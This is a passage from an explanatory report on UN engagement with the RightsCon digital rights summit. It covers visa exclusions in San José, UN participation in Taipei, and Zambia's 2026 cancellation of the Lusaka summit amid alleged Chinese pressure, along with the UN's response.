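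Participants at the 2025 summit in Taipei had a more direct route to the Council through ISHR, an NGO that helps human rights defenders work with the UN. ISHR filmed defenders explaining what they wanted in a planned Council resolution. They asked states to address hate speech, misinformation and sexualised deepfakes, among other things. ISHR then played the video at an event about the resolution, according to its *Human rights defenders and new emerging forms of technology*. Although this was advocacy rather than a UN consultation, it let people at RightsCon comment on a specific UN text before states adopted it.

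### The human rights office's own work

The human rights office has done most of its documented consulting on technology outside RightsCon. Its main project on the subject is B-Tech, which it launched in 2019 to help technology companies and governments apply the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Companies and their critics both attend RightsCon, so it would be a convenient place for B-Tech to gather views. B-Tech may well have done so, particularly in private meetings, but its better-documented meetings were separate events.

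On 12 May 2021, less than four weeks before that year's RightsCon, B-Tech brought large technology companies together with UN special rapporteurs to learn about their work and answer their questions, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech Community of Practice hosts dialogue between UN Special Rapporteurs* (2021). In March 2022, B-Tech gathered views on regulating technology companies for a policymakers' guide, according to Geneva Academy's *Placing Human Rights at the Centre of New Tech Regulations* (2022). In November 2023, it held its own full-day summit on generative AI alongside the UN's annual forum on business and human rights.

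In November 2021, Access Now, which runs RightsCon, and ISHR held a separate meeting with 15 companies, seven UN experts and civil society groups, according to ISHR's *Business & Human Rights* (2021). Participants could repeat what they heard but not who had said it. They wanted more practical guidance for companies, and the UN experts asked companies to respond more often to their calls for input. A small meeting under these rules probably allows franker discussion than a public session.

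The office also led work on human rights due diligence guidance for the UN's own use of technology. The guidance would apply, for example, to a UN agency collecting fingerprints from refugees, which is similar to what worried the rapporteurs in their 2022 statement.

The public discussions of the UN's guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology took place at the Internet Governance Forum. At the 2022 forum, a speaker explained how senior UN officials would endorse the guidance, according to IGF's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2022). The 2023 session covered progress on the final draft and how to put it into practice, according to IGF's *Technology and human rights due diligence at the UN* (2023). OHCHR says it consulted outside stakeholders before publishing the final version, *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2025). Some of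 them may have commented at RightsCon in San José, since it took place six weeks before the fourth draft, but there is no public evidence of a consultation there.

The office did appear on RightsCon's public programme in 2022, when a senior official from the division that works with special rapporteurs spoke with Felicia Anthonio, who ran Access Now's campaign against internet shutdowns, according to RightsCon (2022). It was one of the summit's featured conversations, alongside interviews with political leaders and a technology executive. That format suits presenting work to an audience, whereas Khan's session took place two months before her report, when participants could still influence it.

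## What happens to UN engagement when the host country is the problem?

RightsCon needs its host government to issue visas, let participants through the airport and allow the event to go ahead. If the government doesn't, UN officials lose the chance to meet some or all of the participants. Visa problems kept hundreds of people out of the 2023 summit in San José. In 2026, Zambia's government stopped the summit a week before it was due to open.

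### Visas in San José, diplomacy in Taipei

Access Now had arranged with the Costa Rican authorities for some participants to get visas on arrival. The arrangement failed, and Costa Rica unexpectedly ended visa-free entry for citizens of one country shortly before the summit. According to Access Now's *An open letter to the RightsCon community about RightsCon Costa Rica*, more than 300 applicants didn't get visas. That is about one for every ten people who attended in person. Some of those who did travel faced racial profiling, detention or harassment on the way. Access Now apologised and admitted that it had relied on affected participants to help respond during the summit.

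Most of the people shut out came from what Access Now calls the Global Majority, which includes Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Access Now gave no breakdown by region, so it isn't clear whether Africans fared worst. The summit had an online programme, but online participants couldn't talk to officials between sessions. UN officials who treated the San José summit as a sample of civil society opinion would have heard too little from people with weak passports.

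Taipei raised a different problem in 2025, because the UN doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state. Amnesty International's *Last-minute postponement of RightsCon appears a brazen act of Chinese transnational repression* says China has long pressed intergovernmental bodies to exclude Taiwanese voices. *RightsCon 2025 Successfully Concludes in Taipei*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, lists the UN among the summit's leading participants, but doesn't name any UN official or say whether any came in person. People from the UN probably took part in some form, but there is no good public evidence that UN staff travelled to Taipei. Special rapporteurs may have found it easier to go because they are independent.

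The choice of Taipei may have put off some UN officials, since Taiwan's vice president was a keynote speaker and appearing in public could have been awkward for them. But it gave Taiwanese officials access to discussions they can rarely join. Taiwan's government used the summit for diplomacy, and its digital ministry joined four closed meetings on AI and cybersecurity. The ministry said that hosting had helped Taiwan overcome barriers to taking part in global discussions on AI.

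### Six days in Lusaka

Access Now first visited Zambia in 2024 to plan the summit, and later signed an agreement with the Ministry of Technology and Science. On 3 March 2026, the ministry met the organisers and stressed that the summit fit Zambia's development agenda, according to Human Rights Watch. Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) is the most detailed account of what went wrong, but it gives only Access Now's side.

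On 26 April, the government endorsed RightsCon in a press release. Access Now says the ministry phoned the next day to say that Chinese diplomats were pressuring the government because Taiwanese civil society participants planned to attend in person. Access Now objected and contacted the Taiwanese participants. Soon afterwards, it heard that immigration officers were telling people at the airport that the summit was off.

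On 28 April, a public holiday, a senior ministry official called Access Now to say that RightsCon would be cancelled or postponed, but struggled to say who had decided this or why. He asked for the programme and the list of participants. Access Now sent public information that it says the government already had. State media announced a "postponement" at 9:33 that evening. The technology minister, Felix Mutati, said some speakers and participants were still awaiting "administrative and security clearances", as Pongweni (2026) reported in *Zambia cancels world’s largest digital rights conference after pressure from Chinese government*.

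On 29 April, Access Now's staff went to the ministry for a meeting that never took place, and left a letter asking for another. Thabo Kawana, the top civil servant at the information ministry, then gave a new reason for the postponement. In *Press Statement by Mr Thabo Kawana* (2026), he said the government needed "comprehensive disclosure" about the summit's themes to make sure they fitted national values and policy priorities. He said the summit would take place later but gave no date. A few hours afterwards, Access Now received a similar letter over WhatsApp, its first official written message from the technology ministry.

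The letter didn't explain what Access Now would have to do. Access Now says it learned informally, from several unnamed sources, that it would have to moderate certain topics and exclude some groups, including the Taiwanese participants, both in person and online. It refused, and announced on 29 April that RightsCon would not go ahead in Zambia or online. On 1 May, it published its account and blamed foreign interference.

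In that account, Access Now said it had been about to welcome about 3,700 people, more than 2,600 in person and 1,100 online. In July, RightsCon put the number at more than 5,000 and didn't explain the difference. The lower figure may count registrations, and the higher one may be a forecast.

### Was it China or the election?

Access Now's charge against China is plausible, but most of the public evidence is second-hand. A local organiser told Human Rights Watch that China had complained about the Taiwanese guests, but Human Rights Watch couldn't verify that China played a role in the decision. The Zambian news outlet *News Diggers!* cited unnamed sources who said much the same as the organiser, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Zambia’s cancellation of RightsCon sparks alarm and condemnation*. These accounts may not be independent of each other or of Access Now's. Eric Olander of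 the China Global South Project thought human rights groups had been too quick to blame China without evidence, according to Lingua Sinica's *China’s Long Arm in Lusaka*.

China's embassy in Lusaka didn't immediately respond to Human Rights Watch. Its embassy in Washington didn't immediately respond to Reuters either, according to *Advocacy group Access Now says major human rights conference was canceled* (Satter, 2026).

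China had the means to apply pressure. Zambia owed it $5.7 billion, more than it owed any other government, according to Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia’s Decision*. China had also paid for work on the conference centre, which cost $30 million or $60 million, depending on the source. Three days before the postponement, China announced a $14.6 million grant to Zambia, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights's *What the RightsCon Cancellation Means for Digital Rights* (2026). China also had reasons besides Taiwan to dislike the programme. Amnesty International lists planned sessions on Uyghur forced labour, Chinese surveillance and the export of authoritarian norms.

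The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa thinks the China story was a convenient excuse. He told Heard (2026), in *RightsCon*, that parliament was considering at least 70 bills, some of them repressive. Passing them would have been embarrassing, he said, while thousands of human rights campaigners protested next door at the conference centre. The general election was also due on 13 August. The lawyer Linda Kasonde told Pongweni that the government also seemed to object to speakers on the rights of sexual minorities.

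These domestic explanations don't account well for the timing. The government knew about the election and its own bills when it endorsed RightsCon on 26 April. Gbenga Sesan, who runs the African digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, pointed out to Heard that Zambia had supported a similar forum in 2025, which included sessions on the rights of lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. The comparison isn't perfect, because that forum drew less attention and was further from the election, but it suggests that such sessions alone weren't enough to make the government cancel.

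In late May, Kawana told Heard that "diplomatic sensitivities" had emerged shortly before the event. He denied that external pressure had driven the postponement and called it a precaution. Acknowledging diplomatic sensitivities was still a significant concession, because he hadn't mentioned diplomacy in his April statement. It is also consistent with a complaint from China.

The most convincing explanation comes from Just Security's analysts, who describe Chinese pressure as the main trigger but think Zambia's democratic decline also affected the decision. A government that was already restricting protests and prosecuting journalists had less reason to defend a human rights summit. If the analysts are right, organisers should worry about a host's domestic politics even when the immediate threat comes from abroad.

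### The UN conference next door

The cancellation also disrupted a UN event. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had planned its World Press Freedom Day conference in Lusaka for 4 and 5 May, with RightsCon following from 5 to 8 May. Gladstone (2026) announced this in *RightsCon 2026 + UNESCO* as a partnership to bring the two communities together. It was a much larger commitment than the Tech Envoy's office had made in 2022, when it co-organised one session, though UNESCO wasn't using the partnership to gather views for a particular UN decision.

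On 30 April, UNESCO announced that its conference would be "primarily online", with one event in Lusaka on 4 May, according to GFMD's *RightsCon 2026 Cancellation Is a Blow to Civil Society* (2026). Just Security reports that UNESCO moved some other events to Paris. EFF, a US digital rights group, reports that the organisers postponed the press freedom prize ceremony.

UNESCO kept an event in Lusaka and so did not completely abandon Zambian journalists. But Just Security's analysts saw this as a mixed signal and worried that other African governments would be more willing to cancel such summits if Zambia faced few consequences.

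It's harder to tell which UN sessions were lost at RightsCon itself. The more than 500 planned sessions don't seem to have included a formal UN consultation. The clearest example of a UN-run session for RightsCon participants was a UNESCO conference side event on UN radio stations in conflict zones. UNMAS's *World Press Freedom Day 2026* lists speakers from stations in the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Sudan, and invites participants from both conferences. The organisers may have moved the event online.

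The bigger loss was probably the chance to prepare together for July's Global Dialogue. The Lusaka meeting would also have been the first RightsCon in Sub-Saharan Africa, where many groups can't easily afford to lobby in Geneva or New York.

Zambia had helped to lead the Compact negotiations, as the Net Rights Coalition, a network of digital rights groups, pointed out in a statement signed by more than 130 organisations and others. The signatories argued that the RightsCon programme would have promoted digital rights and the involvement of many different groups, as outlined in the Compact.

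The contradiction was embarrassing for Zambia but not especially surprising. As co-facilitator, Zambia's ambassador had to find wording that governments could accept. He could do that job well in New York without persuading ministers in Lusaka to host their critics or risk a dispute with their largest creditor.

### Romero's legal objection

Romero, the rapporteur on assembly and association, made the strongest criticism of anyone with a UN appointment. She argued that the postponement was effectively a cancellation, because nobody could reschedule such a large event at a few days' notice. Governments may restrict peaceful assemblies only if the restriction is legal, necessary and proportionate. Romero thought Zambia had failed all three tests, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Condemns Zambia’s De Facto Cancellation of RightsCon*.

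To meet the requirement of legality, a restriction needs a basis in law that is clear enough for people to follow, and an official order alone is not enough. Organisers can't know in advance which sessions will offend "national values". Romero said that demanding information about the themes to check them against those values gave the authorities too much control.

On necessity, Romero pointed out that the technology ministry had publicly supported the summit more than two months earlier. She thought its late concern about procedures and diplomatic protocol looked like a justification for disrupting the event.

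Zambia stopped the whole summit, when it could have dealt individually with any speakers who lacked security clearance and let everyone else meet. The proportionality test therefore matters even if, as Zambia could argue, any government may check foreign visitors before a large conference.

Romero also distinguished the right to assemble, which protects the meeting itself, from the right to associate, which protects the lasting networks people build through meetings like RightsCon. She added that restricting civil society so close to an election makes it harder for people to participate freely, and warned that other governments might start vetting international gatherings on political grounds.

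The UN's main spokespeople were much quieter. Deputy spokesperson Farhan Haq discussed World Press Freedom Day in New York on 1 May without mentioning RightsCon or Zambia (United Nations, *Noon Briefing by Farhan Haq, Deputy Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, 2026). The human rights office's spokesman did the same in Geneva that day (UN Geneva transcript, 2026). He did criticise Cambodia by name for convicting opposition activists, so the office was willing to single out a government over free expression.

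Access Now's account came out the same day, so the two spokesmen may not have seen it, but the summit had been off since 29 April. UN officials could have raised the matter with Zambia privately, or publicly at another time.

### What replaced Lusaka?

In July, RightsCon announced a 24-hour online summit for 22 September 2026, the first part of a series called RightsCon Continues. The organisers planned to choose sessions from the original programme to suit a theme of resilience, adaptation and movement building. They also promised an official RightsCon presence at partners' events later in the year, and support for people to attend them. The Internet Society backed the replacement series, and Sweden, which had co-led the Compact talks with Zambia, helped pay for it through its aid agency.

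An online summit avoids visas and border officers, and RightsCon invited intergovernmental organisations to take part. But the summit was much shorter than the four days planned for Lusaka and came two months after the Global Dialogue, too late to help anyone prepare for it. The July announcement included no UN consultation and gave no host or dates for a 2027 summit.

Finding a good host won't be easy. Human Rights Watch argued that events like RightsCon should take place in countries whose governments openly embrace debate on human rights. That standard would probably have ruled out Zambia, but not Costa Rica, which still kept out hundreds of participants. Moving the discussions to UN events wouldn't necessarily help. Saudi Arabia hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum in 2024, and Human Rights Watch says fear of surveillance and reprisals discouraged civil society groups from participating.

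Zambia gained a larger role at the UN despite the cancellation. On 13 October 2026, the General Assembly elected it to the Human Rights Council for three years, starting on 1 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). Sishuwa had told Heard in May that stopping RightsCon showed Zambia was unsuitable for the job, but the four African seats had only four candidates. ISHR's *Uncontested vote lands 15 new States at the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) called the whole vote "a mockery of an election".

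President Hakainde Hichilema said that Zambia's priorities on the Council would include defending women, children and other people at risk, according to Times of Zambia's *Zambia to use UNHRC mandate to champion human rights protection* (2026). Zambia will also have a say in the Council's resolutions on digital technology and in who becomes a special rapporteur.
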